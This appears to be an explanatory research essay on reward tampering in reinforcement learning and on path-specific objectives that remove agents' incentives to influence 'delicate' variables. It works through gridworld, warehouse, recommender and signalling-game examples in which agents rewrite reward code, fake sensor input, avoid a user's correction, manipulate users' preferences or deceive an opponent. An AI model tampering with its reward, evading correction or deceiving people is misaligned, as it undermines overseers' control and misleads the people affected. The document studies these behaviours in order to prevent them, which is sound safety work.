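In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the conditions are that the agent neither walks around the user nor visits the parameter tiles. In another example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which always gives the maximum reward. The forged update may arrive through the ordinary channel, but the designer was relying on the manufacturer to write the updates.

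Formally, the conditions are a set of state-action pairs. They are necessary because the model uses a single probability distribution for the next setting of the reward function, covering both the user's corrections and the agent's edits. Everitt and colleagues say that the conditions typically include the agent not tampering with the source code or the feedback. That alone would be circular, so a designer has to state the conditions in concrete terms, as with the tiles in the gridworld.

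Tampering with the inputs needs a separate definition, because the reward program may remain untouched. The program relies on a relation between its observations and the features of the world that matter to the task. Everitt and colleagues write this as

$$O_t=O(S_t;\Theta^O_t)$$

where $\Theta^O_t$ sets the relation. Some variation is harmless. If the agent and the reward program share a camera, the relation changes whenever the agent turns its head. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relation outside the range that the designer intended.

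A second gridworld illustrates this. The agent and the reward program get a view of only four tiles, and the program gives reward for diamonds that appear in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

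The definition refers to task-relevant features because such a trick can leave the relation between the camera and the full state intact. A camera facing a picture still shows whatever is in front of it, but its response to diamonds has changed. If someone now put a real diamond in the goal area by hand, the program's input might not change.

### The labels that a standard model lacks

Both definitions use distinctions that a Markov decision process, the usual formal model of reinforcement learning, lacks. That model contains states, actions, transition probabilities and a fixed rule that assigns rewards to states. Everitt and colleagues observe that one cannot tell from such a model whether an agent has tampered with its reward function.

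To see why, treat the two reward parameters of the first gridworld as part of the state. The reward becomes a fixed function of this larger state:

$$R'(S,\Theta)=R(S;\Theta)$$

No action can change R'. Stepping on the diamond parameter's tile takes the agent to a state from which it can collect more reward, as picking up a key might in a video game. A game designer could publish the same table of transitions and rewards as a puzzle in which players are supposed to find the switches. The optimal behaviour would be the same, but nobody would call it tampering. Whether behaviour counts as tampering depends on which variables the designer regards as the implemented reward function, and on the conditions under which the designer trusts that function.

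The same ambiguity can arise when an agent looks back at its own training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an AI that could not tamper while it was learning. It might later reinterpret its past rewards as products of the reward mechanism, as a trained bear might attribute its fish to the person who hands them over. Both interpretations fit the training history, but they imply different behaviour once the AI can take control of the mechanism.

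### Code, cameras and careless rewards

The test works best when an agent rewrites the reward code. The change affects reward through the path A → Θ → R and breaks a condition that any designer would rely on. When the change increases reward, as in the last row of the warehouse table, T(a) is positive, which matches the ordinary judgement that rewriting reward code is tampering.

Fake sensor input requires more care in choosing what to block. In the second gridworld every reward passes through the observation, so blocking all paths through O would also remove the credit for real diamonds. The designer has to block the arrow from the action to $\Theta^O$ and leave the route through the task state open:

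A → S → O → R

A → $\Theta^O$ → O → R

Taping a picture to the lens uses the lower path, and so does turning the camera towards a shelf that the robot has just filled. If the program then detects the parcels on the shelf and gives reward for them, T(a) is positive. Everitt and colleagues' definition allows the camera turn because the relation stays within its intended range. Blocking a path makes no exception for an intended range and excludes harmless values of the variable along with harmful ones, so the path test is stricter here than either their definition or common sense.

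Suppose the warehouse program pays for every parcel on the shelf because the designer forgot to exclude broken ones. The robot throws parcels onto the shelf and earns full reward even if they break. It has changed neither the program nor the accuracy of its input, so the whole effect passes through S and T(a) is zero. Everitt and colleagues also exclude this kind of "gaming" from reward tampering, though they add that the categories overlap, since fooling the reward function with false input is one way of gaming it. The classification seems right, but a T(a) of zero doesn't mean that the robot is doing what the designer intended.

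### Avoiding the user and asking for a correction

Everitt and colleagues also count preventing updates to the reward function as reward tampering. The agent that walks around the user prevents such an update, so its reward function stays as it was at the start. Whether the test detects any influence therefore depends on the default.

The table shows the results of applying T to three runs in the first gridworld, per time step once the objects are in the goal area. The parameters keep their wrong initial values if the default is to stand still, and take their correct values if the default is to visit the user.

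| What the agent does | Observed reward | T, default: stand still | T, default: visit the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the user, delivers the diamond | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Goes round the user, delivers both rocks | +2 | 0 | +4 |
| Gets both parameters to +1, delivers everything | +3 | +2 | +4 |

If the default is standing still, the test does not classify the agent that evades correction as tampering. It also assigns the agent that accepts correction exactly as much illegitimate reward as the agent that rewrites its own parameters. If the default is visiting the user, the test's results for all three agents match the designer's conditions. T then equals the observed reward minus the intended reward, because this default gives the reward function the setting the designer intended.

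One might hope to avoid this dependence by drawing a finer diagram, with a variable C for whether the user makes a correction. The designer could then leave A → C → Θ → R open and block only the direct route from the action to Θ. That would permit asking for a correction. But avoiding the user works through C as well, so the open path would also permit evasion. The two actions move the same variable in opposite directions, and no choice of paths can approve one while rejecting the other. Only the default can separate them, and a designer who makes visiting the user the default has already decided that the agent owes the user a visit. (Which paths a designer should regard as intended in the first place is a further dispute.)

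### Accidents and cancelling effects

Neither Everitt and colleagues' definition nor T(a) depends on purpose. A robot that trips over a cable and disconnects the scoring computer has influenced the reward process by causing a condition to fail. Most people would call this a fault or an accident and reserve "tampering" for something done on purpose.

Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could knock them into a river. The person's position is an example of delicate state, a part of the environment that is hard to specify a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence. An agent that calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path takes the long route. But if it occasionally acts at random and knocks the person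 into the river by accident, it then deliberately takes the short route and collects 10.

Over the whole run, T is 10, because the short route would have earned nothing with the person still in the way. For the second decision alone, T is zero, because the person is already in the river whatever the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues consider the second decision acceptable in many cases, because the agent is responding to a change it did not seek. That is reasonable for a shorter route, but it seems less so for a robot that accidentally breaks its scoring system and then exploits the fault for a month.

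Effects can also cancel. Suppose a robot shelves one parcel, worth 1 point, edits a file to gain 3 points, and unplugs a scanner, which loses it 3. Its reward is 1, the same as for the parcel alone, so T for the two blocked paths together is zero. Measured separately, the paths contribute +3 and −3. Effects can also cancel in an average over episodes, for instance if a corrupted file adds 3 points on half of all days and removes 3 on the others. An auditor should therefore compute the effect for each path and each episode. Training is less prone to this problem, because an objective that ignores both paths gives the robot no reason to touch the file or the scanner.

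### What does a missing incentive say about intention?

The accident suggests that ordinary judgement depends partly on why an agent acted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn that idea into a calculation. Hold some outcomes at the values that the agent's action would give them, and ask whether an alternative action would then be at least as good for the agent. If so, and if no smaller set of outcomes would have been enough, the agent intended to affect those outcomes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* builds on this definition. Leaving out its treatment of random settings, the central condition is

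$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

where U is the agent's utility, π its policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $Y_\pi$ the outcomes that π would produce. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If the payment were guaranteed, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the payment. If only the destruction of the car were guaranteed, he would still start it, so he does not intend that.

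The condition distinguishes between the cancelling effects better than T does. The robot earns 1 point by acting and, we assume, 0 by waiting. If the extra 3 points were guaranteed, waiting would earn 3, so the robot intends the edit. If the loss of 3 were guaranteed, waiting would earn −3, so the robot does not intend to unplug the scanner.

The verdict depends on the alternatives considered, much as T depends on the default action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He values the money at 5 and her approval at 3, and working costs him 1, so the job is worth 7. If the alternative is not working, he intends both outcomes, because getting only one of them without working would be worth less to him than the job. If the alternative is another job that pays the same, pleases his parents and is worth 6 to him, he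 intends only to impress his girlfriend.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that intention and control incentives both require a directed path from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility. Farquhar and colleagues therefore interpret removing these paths from the objective as creating an agent that does not intend to affect the delicate state. They distinguish this agent, which may still change the state as a side effect, from one that tries to keep the state constant.

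They also assume the converse, that an agent with an incentive over a variable influences it intentionally whenever it influences it at all. This isn't always true. Suppose the robot earns 2 points for one parcel if it waits. If it sorts, it delivers five parcels but jolts the scoring console, so each parcel earns only 1 point. The robot sorts and earns 5. It has a control incentive on Θ, since five parcels at the old rate would earn 10, and it has influenced Θ. But the lower rate isn't part of its reason for sorting. Even if the rate were guaranteed to fall to 1, waiting would earn just 1 point, which is still less than the 5 from sorting. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the robot therefore reduced the rate unintentionally.

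The absence of an incentive does not always rule out intention either. In the warehouse with the cap, an optimal robot has no control incentive on Θ. But a robot that edits the file earns 2, and waiting would also earn 2 if the edit were guaranteed. This robot therefore intends the edit relative to waiting, even though sorting would have been better. A missing path rules out both incentive and intention. A missing incentive does not rule out this robot's intention because it concerns only optimal policies, and the robot's policy is not optimal.

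Intention also differs from blame. *The Reasons that Agents Act* captures only direct intent, but the law sometimes recognises indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects, such as the deaths when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately, by how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have. They reduce the blame if the alternative was burdensome. A robot may be blameworthy in this sense if it foresees that its sorting will corrupt the scoring file, even if it doesn't intend the corruption.

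Conversely, an agent may intend a change that nobody objects to. The agent that goes around the user intends to keep its reward function uncorrected, because if the old setting were guaranteed, it would earn just as much by passing the user. By the same reasoning, the agent that passes the user to get credit for its diamond intends the correction. The designer can therefore use intention to distinguish both cases from an accident, but not to determine which of the two agents is tampering.

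The condition refers to the agent's own causal model, which outsiders rarely know. *The Reasons that Agents Act* therefore adds a behavioural version, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. In the warehouse, an investigator could set Θ to its edited value and check whether the robot still goes to the file. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) emphasises that such a definition relies on behaviour rather than mental states. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that an agent can have intentions without any model of the world. For agents that estimate their future reward, it suggests a test based on disappointment. If the paper is right, a robot that learned to edit the file by trial and error could intend the edit without representing the path through Θ.

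The behavioural test also shows that a designer cannot infer an agent's intentions from its training objective alone. In CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. The training reward gave an optimal agent an incentive to get the coin, but by the behavioural test, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for what this agent did. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. Removing the incentive to edit Θ from an objective therefore determines what an optimal agent for that objective would intend, but the intentions of the agent that training produces have to be tested empirically.

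## How is an agent trained on a path-specific objective?

A path-specific objective scores an action by the agent's gain over the default action, minus T(a), the part of that gain that came through blocked paths. In the first warehouse example, where waiting is the default, sorting raises the reward from 1 to 2 and scores 1. Editing the scoring file scores 0, because with the file as waiting would have left it, the one parcel on the shelf earns one point, the same as waiting. The robot therefore has an incentive to sort but not to edit.

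### Robust and delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to agents that act over many steps. They divide the environment at each time t into a robust state $S_t$ and a delicate state $Z_t$. In the warehouse, the shelf is robust and the scoring file is delicate.

Delicate state, like the person's position in the ice-cream example, is hard to specify a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence. A reward may be hard to specify because the possible values have no acceptable ranking, as with a user's political views, or because one exists but nobody trusts the designers to write it down. If Z is the price of an asset, the obvious reward may be illegal, because an agent rewarded for moving the price may be manipulating the market. A designer may also leave Z unrewarded on purpose, for instance because a second agent uses it to measure the first agent's performance.

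The second condition concerns only deliberate influence. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between security and safety in computing. A program that makes users type a confirmation before it deletes their files prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. Their method is meant for parts of the world that similarly withstand accidental influence, a property they call stability, but not an agent that is trying to exploit them. Their typical examples are reward tampering and the manipulation of users' preferences. Whether a given reward process is stable is a separate, empirical question.

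A reward function that doesn't mention Z can still give the agent an incentive to influence Z. In the ice-cream example, suppose the designer rewards the agent for arriving before the ice cream melts and leaves the person on the path out of the reward function. The person's position determines whether the agent arrives in time, so the agent can still get more reward by moving them. The agent's action affects Z, which affects S, which affects the reward.

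### Cutting the arrows into Z

In the general model, the next robust state and the next delicate state can each depend on both current states and on the action. To score an action taken at time t, Farquhar and colleagues remove two kinds of arrow from that time onwards:

$$A_{t'}\to Z_{t'+1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{t'}\to Z_{t'+1}\qquad (t'\ge t)$$

Removing only the first kind would leave an indirect path. In the warehouse with the self-updating scoring file, for example, the robot could still change the file by changing the shelf.

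The arrows out of Z stay, so the delicate state can still affect the robust state, the reward and the agent's later decisions. The agent can therefore take account of a blocked path or a changed scoring rate, but it gets no credit for causing either. The removal applies only when the score is calculated, and the action still affects Z as before in the real environment.

Write G′ for the diagram without these arrows, $\bar a$ for the default action, π for the policy that the agent will follow after the current action, and $\mathcal U$ for the total reward. For one setting ε of the random terms, Farquhar and colleagues define the path-specific objective as

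$$\mathcal U^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon)=SE_{G'}(a,\bar a;\,\mathcal U,\epsilon)$$

The right-hand side is Pearl's path-specific effect of a on total reward, relative to $\bar a$, when only the arrows in G′ carry a's influence. Fixing π leaves a single decision in the model. Otherwise, the effect of the current action would depend on unspecified later choices.

Their main proposition gives a simpler form:

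$$\mathcal U^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon)=\mathcal U_{\pi,\mathbf Z_{\bar a},a}(\epsilon)-\mathcal U_{\pi,\bar a}(\epsilon)$$

The first term is the total reward under action a, with every later value of Z set to what it would have been under the default action. The second is the total reward under the default action. This follows from Pearl's procedure, because no arrow in G′ leads from the action to any later Z. Z therefore keeps its default values, and everything else responds to a as usual. The second term is the same for every candidate action, so a designer can leave it out without changing which action scores highest. Training on a path-specific objective therefore amounts to maximising ordinary reward in a model where Z behaves as if the agent had taken the default action.

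An optimal agent for this objective therefore also has no instrumental control incentive on Z. Such an agent is optimal for ordinary reward in the modified model, so we assess its incentives in that model. No directed path runs from the action to Z in the modified model, which rules out the incentive by the criterion that Everitt and colleagues proved.

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains the incentive by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that influences the world only through Z and one that influences it in every other way. The agent has an incentive on Z if the first copy affects its reward. The path-specific objective fixes that copy at the default action, so the agent's choice cannot change its reward through Z.

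Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes the agent's task as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable. This describes the score well, but the agent doesn't need to believe that it lacks this influence. A robot trained this way may correctly predict that an edit would raise its observed reward. That prediction gives it no incentive to make the edit, because its training never counted that part of the reward.

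### The training procedure

The definition translates into a loop:

1. **Mark the delicate state.** The designer draws a causal diagram and decides which variables belong to Z. This requires knowledge of how the environment works and a judgement about which influences are acceptable. The designer must also be able to observe Z at least in part, which is hard if Z is something like a person's beliefs.
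2. **Choose a default.** The designer specifies an action, or a whole policy, with which to compare the agent's choices.
3. **Assume a policy for later actions.** Usually this is what the agent currently expects to do in future.
4. **Generate stand-in values for Z.** The designer predicts how Z would develop under the default. A full prediction needs a model of the environment, though there are shortcuts, such as freezing Z at its current value.
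5. **Simulate the candidate action.** Starting from the current state, the simulator works out the robust state and the rewards under the candidate action and the assumed later policy. Wherever a function or the later policy would read Z, it receives the stand-in value. This step requires a model of how S changes and a reward function that the designer can run on chosen inputs.
6. **Update the policy.** A standard reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely.
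7. **Act and start again.** The agent acts in the environment, and the next round begins at step 3 from the state it actually reached, including the actual value of Z.

The simulation in steps 4 and 5 need not add much to the training time. In a simulated content recommender, Farquhar and colleagues found that computing the objective made training less than 15 per cent longer.

The stand-in values must not depend on anything downstream of the action being scored. If the warehouse program gets its stand-in for Θ by reading the scoring file after the robot has acted, and the robot has edited the file, then the stand-in is the edited value. The edit then affects the score through the path that was meant to be blocked. If all the stand-ins are the values that the agent's own behaviour produces, the objective is identical to the ordinary one. Farquhar and colleagues add that the stand-ins must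 not depend on the policy under training, because the standard guarantees that a learning algorithm will converge no longer apply if they do.

A learned model can also bring the excluded effect back into the objective. Carey and colleagues consider a social media system that is rewarded for clicks and can get more by changing its users' opinions. Nobody can stop posts from influencing opinions, but a designer can reward the system for the clicks that a model predicts from each user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. If the designer fits that model to people who have already seen hundreds of posts, its predictions will include the effect of changed opinions. Carey and colleagues therefore suggest a model that treats posts as independent, or one fitted to users who have each seen only one post. Carey points out that the system still has an incentive to increase the predicted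 clicks, so it still looks for posts that people want to read.

Many learning algorithms have another component that can reopen a blocked path. In an actor-critic system, an actor chooses actions and a critic, which learns to predict the actual reward, scores them. In their post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues note that such an actor behaves as if it were trying to control the environment, even though it does not meet the single-agent definition of having a control incentive. A critic fitted to observed rewards would give a high score to editing the scoring file, and the actor would learn to edit it. To keep the path blocked, the designer would have to fit the critic to rewards computed with the stand-in values.

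If an agent can't see all of Z, it can't calculate its own objective. The designer can still calculate it during training if the designer knows the hidden part.

### The ice-cream example in full

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the objective in the small environment with the melting ice cream. The only delicate variable is the person's position, either on the path or in the river. The agent has three actions.

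| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person falls in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

At the start, the person is on the path. A standard agent compares 1 for the long path with 0 + 10 for barging and then taking the short path, so it barges.

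The path-specific agent's simulation uses the person's current position as the stand-in value, so the person stays on the short path at every step, whatever the agent does. Barging scores nothing, and neither does taking the short path afterward, because the simulated person is still in the way. The long path still scores 1, so the agent takes it.

These payoffs alone leave a tie, however, because the objective removes the agent's reason to push the person without giving it a reason not to. Barging and then taking the *long* path also scores 0 + 1 = 1, since the table doesn't penalise a late arrival. Any discount on later rewards breaks the tie in favour of setting off at once. But if an agent without such a discount broke the tie by barging, the person would really be in the river, and the agent would then prefer the short path and its 10 points.

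To measure what the designer really wants, Farquhar and colleagues define a corrected reward that subtracts 11 points for barging. None of the agents receives it. They also test a path-specific agent that takes a random action with probability 0.1 at each step. These are their results:

| Agent | Behaviour | Average observed reward | Average after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
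| Path-specific, no random actions | takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | takes the long path, or the short one after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

After an accident, the next round of the procedure starts from the state the agent actually reached. The stand-in value is then "river", so the short path scores 10 and the long path scores 1.

The agent doesn't learn to barge from the accident, because the path-specific objective scores the push as if the person were still on the path, so the 10 points that followed don't count towards it. An ordinary learner that had the same accident would credit the push with those 10 points and would push on purpose next time.

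The difference between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that the agent barges in roughly one episode in twenty, with a penalty of 11 points each time. An agent that still took the long path after an accident would incur the same penalties without the larger reward. By the same rough arithmetic, it would average about 0.5 after the penalties, so responding to the new situation is better even by the designer's corrected measure. The path-specific agents' low observed reward is not a defect either, because the observed reward leaves out the harm to the person.

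### How does this differ from a penalty?

In this environment, a designer could simply penalise barging. With an 11-point penalty, barging and taking the short path yields −1, so a standard agent takes the long path. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this would work here, but say their method is for cases in which nobody can write the penalty down.

To use a penalty, the designer has to know how large to make it and which behaviours it should cover. In the example, any penalty below 9 points fails because the agent would still score higher by pushing, and even the 11-point penalty would fail if the ice cream were worth 100 points. The path-specific agent would take the long path in both cases, because its objective excludes any gain from moving the person. With this objective, the designer also doesn't need to list forbidden behaviours. An agent that lured the person away with a false alarm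 would escape a penalty for barging, but the path-specific objective would still exclude whatever it gained by changing the person's position.

A drawback of this breadth is that the path-specific agent would also gain nothing by politely asking the person to step aside, because the request works by changing the person's position. With a penalty for barging instead, the agent could still benefit from asking.

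Another alternative is to discourage every change to the delicate state, whatever the agent's reason for making it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a version for systems that may alter what people want, such as a recommender whose short, stimulating videos gradually reduce its users' attention spans. The method compares people's preferences under the system with their preferences under a baseline policy, and limits both the shift in a single step and the total shift over a period.

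Like the path-specific objective, this constraint needs a prediction of how Z would develop under some default. The constraint limits the gap between the actual Z and the predicted one, whereas the path-specific objective computes the reward from the predicted Z and places no limit on the gap. Each method therefore permits something that the other prevents. A recommender with a limit on its influence could use all the influence it is allowed to deliberately make its users more predictable, if that brought in more clicks. A path-specific recommender would have no reason to do so. But suppose the agent on the long path carries a ladder that knocks the person into the river as it passes. The fall contributes nothing to the agent's reward, so the path-specific objective does not discourage it, while a limit on changes to Z would count it in full.

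A cruder rule that penalised any departure of Z from its starting value could make matters worse, because if the person on the path decided to walk home, the agent would lose points unless it stopped them. The path-specific objective gives the agent no incentive to stop them, and neither does a penalty measured against a prediction of what people would do anyway.

### When the task needs the blocked path

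In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained agents on path-specific objectives in two small games, where the delicate variable is another player's decision. In their version of the method, they remove the arrow from the agent's decision to the other player's, assign a behaviour to the variables that have lost an input, and then train the agent in the altered game.

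In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The opponent attacks if the signaller retreats but not if it defends. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating, so the standard agent always defends, which deceives the opponent when the agent is weak.

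With the arrow removed, the opponent's decision is the same whatever the signaller does. The agent's choice then affects only the points for taking the suitable action, so it learns to retreat when it is weak. The payoffs imply that this honesty lowers the agent's average score in the unaltered game from 2.9 points to 2.8.

In the second game, the agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message to a player who has to guess it. The agent earns points when the guess is right, but in one round in ten a particular wrong guess earns it more. An honest agent would do well by always reporting the true number. But all the agent's points depend on the other player's guess, so with the arrow removed every policy scores the same, and the path-specific agent learned nothing.

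Sahbane and colleagues compare this with shielding, in which a monitor checks each policy before the agent may adopt it. Their shield starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a better one only if a program finds no deception in any possible situation. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. This method requires a definition of deception that a program can check, a safe policy to start from, and enough computing power to examine every situation, which may be unrealistic outside such small games. Both games last a single step, and Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that the best policies can be worked out on paper, so the results illustrate how the two methods behave but don't show how they would perform at scale.

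The failure in the second game comes from the choice of Z, because the objective removes honest influence on the other player along with deception. A warehouse robot can shelve parcels without touching the scoring file, so blocking every path through the file removes nothing the designer wanted. But a tutoring system is meant to change what its pupils believe, so if the designer marked those beliefs as delicate, the system would get no credit for teaching.

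## Which values should stand in on a blocked path?

When a designer marks pupils' knowledge as delicate, a tutoring system still has to decide how difficult to make its answers, and the right difficulty depends on what the pupils know. Blocking the arrow from the system's action to that knowledge removes an input without replacing it. The same problem arises in the warehouse example, because R = Θ·S can't be calculated without a value for Θ.

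On a blocked path, Pearl's definition uses the value that Θ would have under the default action. The designer must still choose that default, specify how the agent would behave after its first step, and estimate the resulting values. Farquhar and colleagues point out that any default gives a well-defined effect, but some are more useful once training optimises an agent against them.

### What may the stand-in depend on?

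Under the two conditions from the training procedure, the stand-in value must not depend on anything downstream of the action being scored, and it should not depend on the policy being trained.

An agent whose stand-in breaks only the second condition may still have no incentive on Z during any single update, because the stand-in stays fixed while the algorithm compares actions. But the update changes the policy, which changes the stand-in, so the action that was best before the update may not be best after it. Convergence proofs for reinforcement learning assume that an action taken in a given state keeps the same expected consequences throughout training.

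Both conditions allow the stand-in to depend on the past. The contents of the scoring file just before the robot acts are not downstream of that act, even if the robot wrote them an hour earlier.

### Three baselines

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways of producing a stand-in for Z, n steps after the current time t:

$$\text{policy baseline:}\quad \bar z\sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$$

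$$\text{state baseline:}\quad \bar z\sim \hat p(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$$

$$\text{fixed state:}\quad \bar z=z_t$$

A policy baseline simulates a trusted policy $\bar\pi$ from the present state and records how Z develops. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option. It is also the most demanding, because the simulator has to reproduce how the whole environment responds to the trusted policy at every step. Even with a perfect simulator, the designer still has to decide which policy to trust. For their simulated content recommender, Farquhar and colleagues used a policy that picks articles at random.

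A state baseline skips the actions and applies a rule, $\hat p$, for how Z normally evolves. For the recommender, the rule was that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at every step. The designer needs records of Z over time, or at least a good idea of its usual course. If those records come from people who used an earlier recommender, the "normal" drift includes that recommender's influence. This doesn't violate either condition, since today's action can't affect old records, but the new system is then scored as if its predecessor were still running.

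The rule has to compute the stand-in values forward in time from $s_t$ and $z_t$ alone. A warehouse rule that used the later shelf counts produced by the candidate action would reopen the blocked path through the shelf.

Freezing Z at its present value takes one measurement and no forecast, so it suits variables that change little during the task. It fails when Z would have changed anyway. Suppose the agent in the ice-cream example could also wait, and the person blocking the short path is about to walk home. If the baseline were a policy of waiting, the simulation would include the person leaving, and the agent could earn the 10 points by waiting for the short path. With the person's position frozen, the short path stays blocked in every simulated future, so the agent takes the long one and earns only 1 point.

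### A simple answer or a technical one

All three baselines remove the control incentive on Z, but agents trained with different baselines can still behave differently. Suppose an assistant answers a question that a user will need for a project next month. A simple answer earns 5 points, and a technical answer earns z points, where z is the user's expertise when the project starts. The designer marks z as delicate so that the assistant has no reason to change its users' expertise to suit its answers.

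The user's expertise is now 2. If the assistant stayed silent, the user would work through the manual alone and reach 4. In past records, users in this position normally reach 6, many of them with help from colleagues.

| Stand-in for z | Value | Simple answer | Technical answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | 2 | 5 | 2 | simple |
| Policy baseline: stay silent | 4 | 5 | 4 | simple |
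| State baseline: normal learning | 6 | 5 | 6 | technical |

The choice switches when the stand-in passes 5. None of the rows has a control incentive, so we can't use its absence to decide which row is right. The rows differ in how well they predict this user. If the user has no helpful colleagues and actually reaches 4, an assistant trained on the state baseline gives the technical answer and earns 4 when it could have earned 5.

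Using a single number for z can also give the wrong result. Suppose the normal value of 6 is an average over users, half of whom stay at 2 and half of whom reach 10, and suppose a technical answer never earns more than 7. Its expected reward is then (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5, so the simple answer wins, whereas plugging in the average of 6 would favor the technical one. Farquhar and colleagues' policy and state baselines handle such cases correctly because they draw the stand-in from a distribution.

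If the default policy teaches the user instead of staying silent, and a month of lessons would bring z to 8, the technical answer scores 8 and wins easily. But the default policy runs only in the simulator, so the real user never gets the lessons. The real user works through the manual, reaches 4 and struggles with the technical answer.

This default also doesn't encourage the assistant to teach. The stand-in would be 8 with or without a lesson from the assistant, so the lesson would score nothing, and any time it took would count against it. A teaching default gives sensible scores when somebody else does the teaching, such as when the user has enrolled on a course. A designer who wants the assistant itself to teach has to unblock the path or reward the lessons directly.

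### When the delicate state is what someone wants

The choice between a fixed state and a policy baseline matters more when Z includes a person's preferences, because the reward may then be that person's own evaluation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use θ for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome. They argue that a system's effect on θ can be called "influence" only relative to a baseline, and they use a policy that always does nothing.

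Two of the eight objectives they examine correspond to baselines discussed here. One judges the whole future by the person's initial preferences, which amounts to freezing Z at the start. The other, which they call the natural shifts objective and liken to Farquhar and colleagues' proposal, weights each possible θ by the probability that the person would have held it at that time if the system had done nothing:

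$$\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\;R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it does, he becomes a believer and wants more of them, but if it stops, he returns to his old views and wants none. Suppose Bob is a believer when the system starts. With his preferences frozen at that point, the best policy is to feed him conspiracy theories indefinitely and draw him back in if he happens to recover. They call this reward lock-in. Under natural shifts, the system scores the later steps by the views Bob would have held if left alone, so it has no such incentive to continue.

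Using natural shifts has a drawback too, because the objective then leaves out any improvement in people's preferences that only the system could bring about. Such improvements are much of the point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

Neither baseline rules out harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would never become one unaided. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. Left alone, he would keep longing to be a poet, so both baselines use that ambition as the stand-in. An assistant trained on either would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then rate his life at −10 at every step. A path-specific objective does not count the change in what he wants, because it is a by-product of the change in his career.

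One of Carroll and colleagues' proposals avoids choosing a single θ. It accepts a policy only if that policy scores at least as high as inaction under every θ the person could come to hold, and then picks an accepted policy that no other beats under every θ. This can be very restrictive, and in Bob's case only inaction qualifies. In the expertise example, the rule is too loose to choose between the two answers. If silence earns nothing, both answers beat it at z = 2, 4 and 6, and neither beats the other at all three values.

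### From the start of the episode or from the present step?

The formulas for the three baselines start from the present values $s_t$ and $z_t$. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest freezing Z at its initial value, $Z_0$, and in the recommender they held preferences at their values from the start of training. The present and initial values are the same at the first step but can differ afterwards.

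Researchers who study side effects have examined a closely related choice. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β is the penalty's weight. They test several baselines in small gridworlds.

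A starting-state baseline has the same fault as the crude penalty that would have stopped the person on the path from walking home. In a sushi restaurant, for example, an agent with this baseline takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline instead compares the current state with the state that would exist by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent does not interfere. But in another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

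The stepwise inaction baseline follows the agent's actual history up to the last step and replaces only the latest action with doing nothing. The agent is then penalized once for each change and has no reason to undo the rescue. In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate inaction from both the actual state and the baseline state and compare the two futures.

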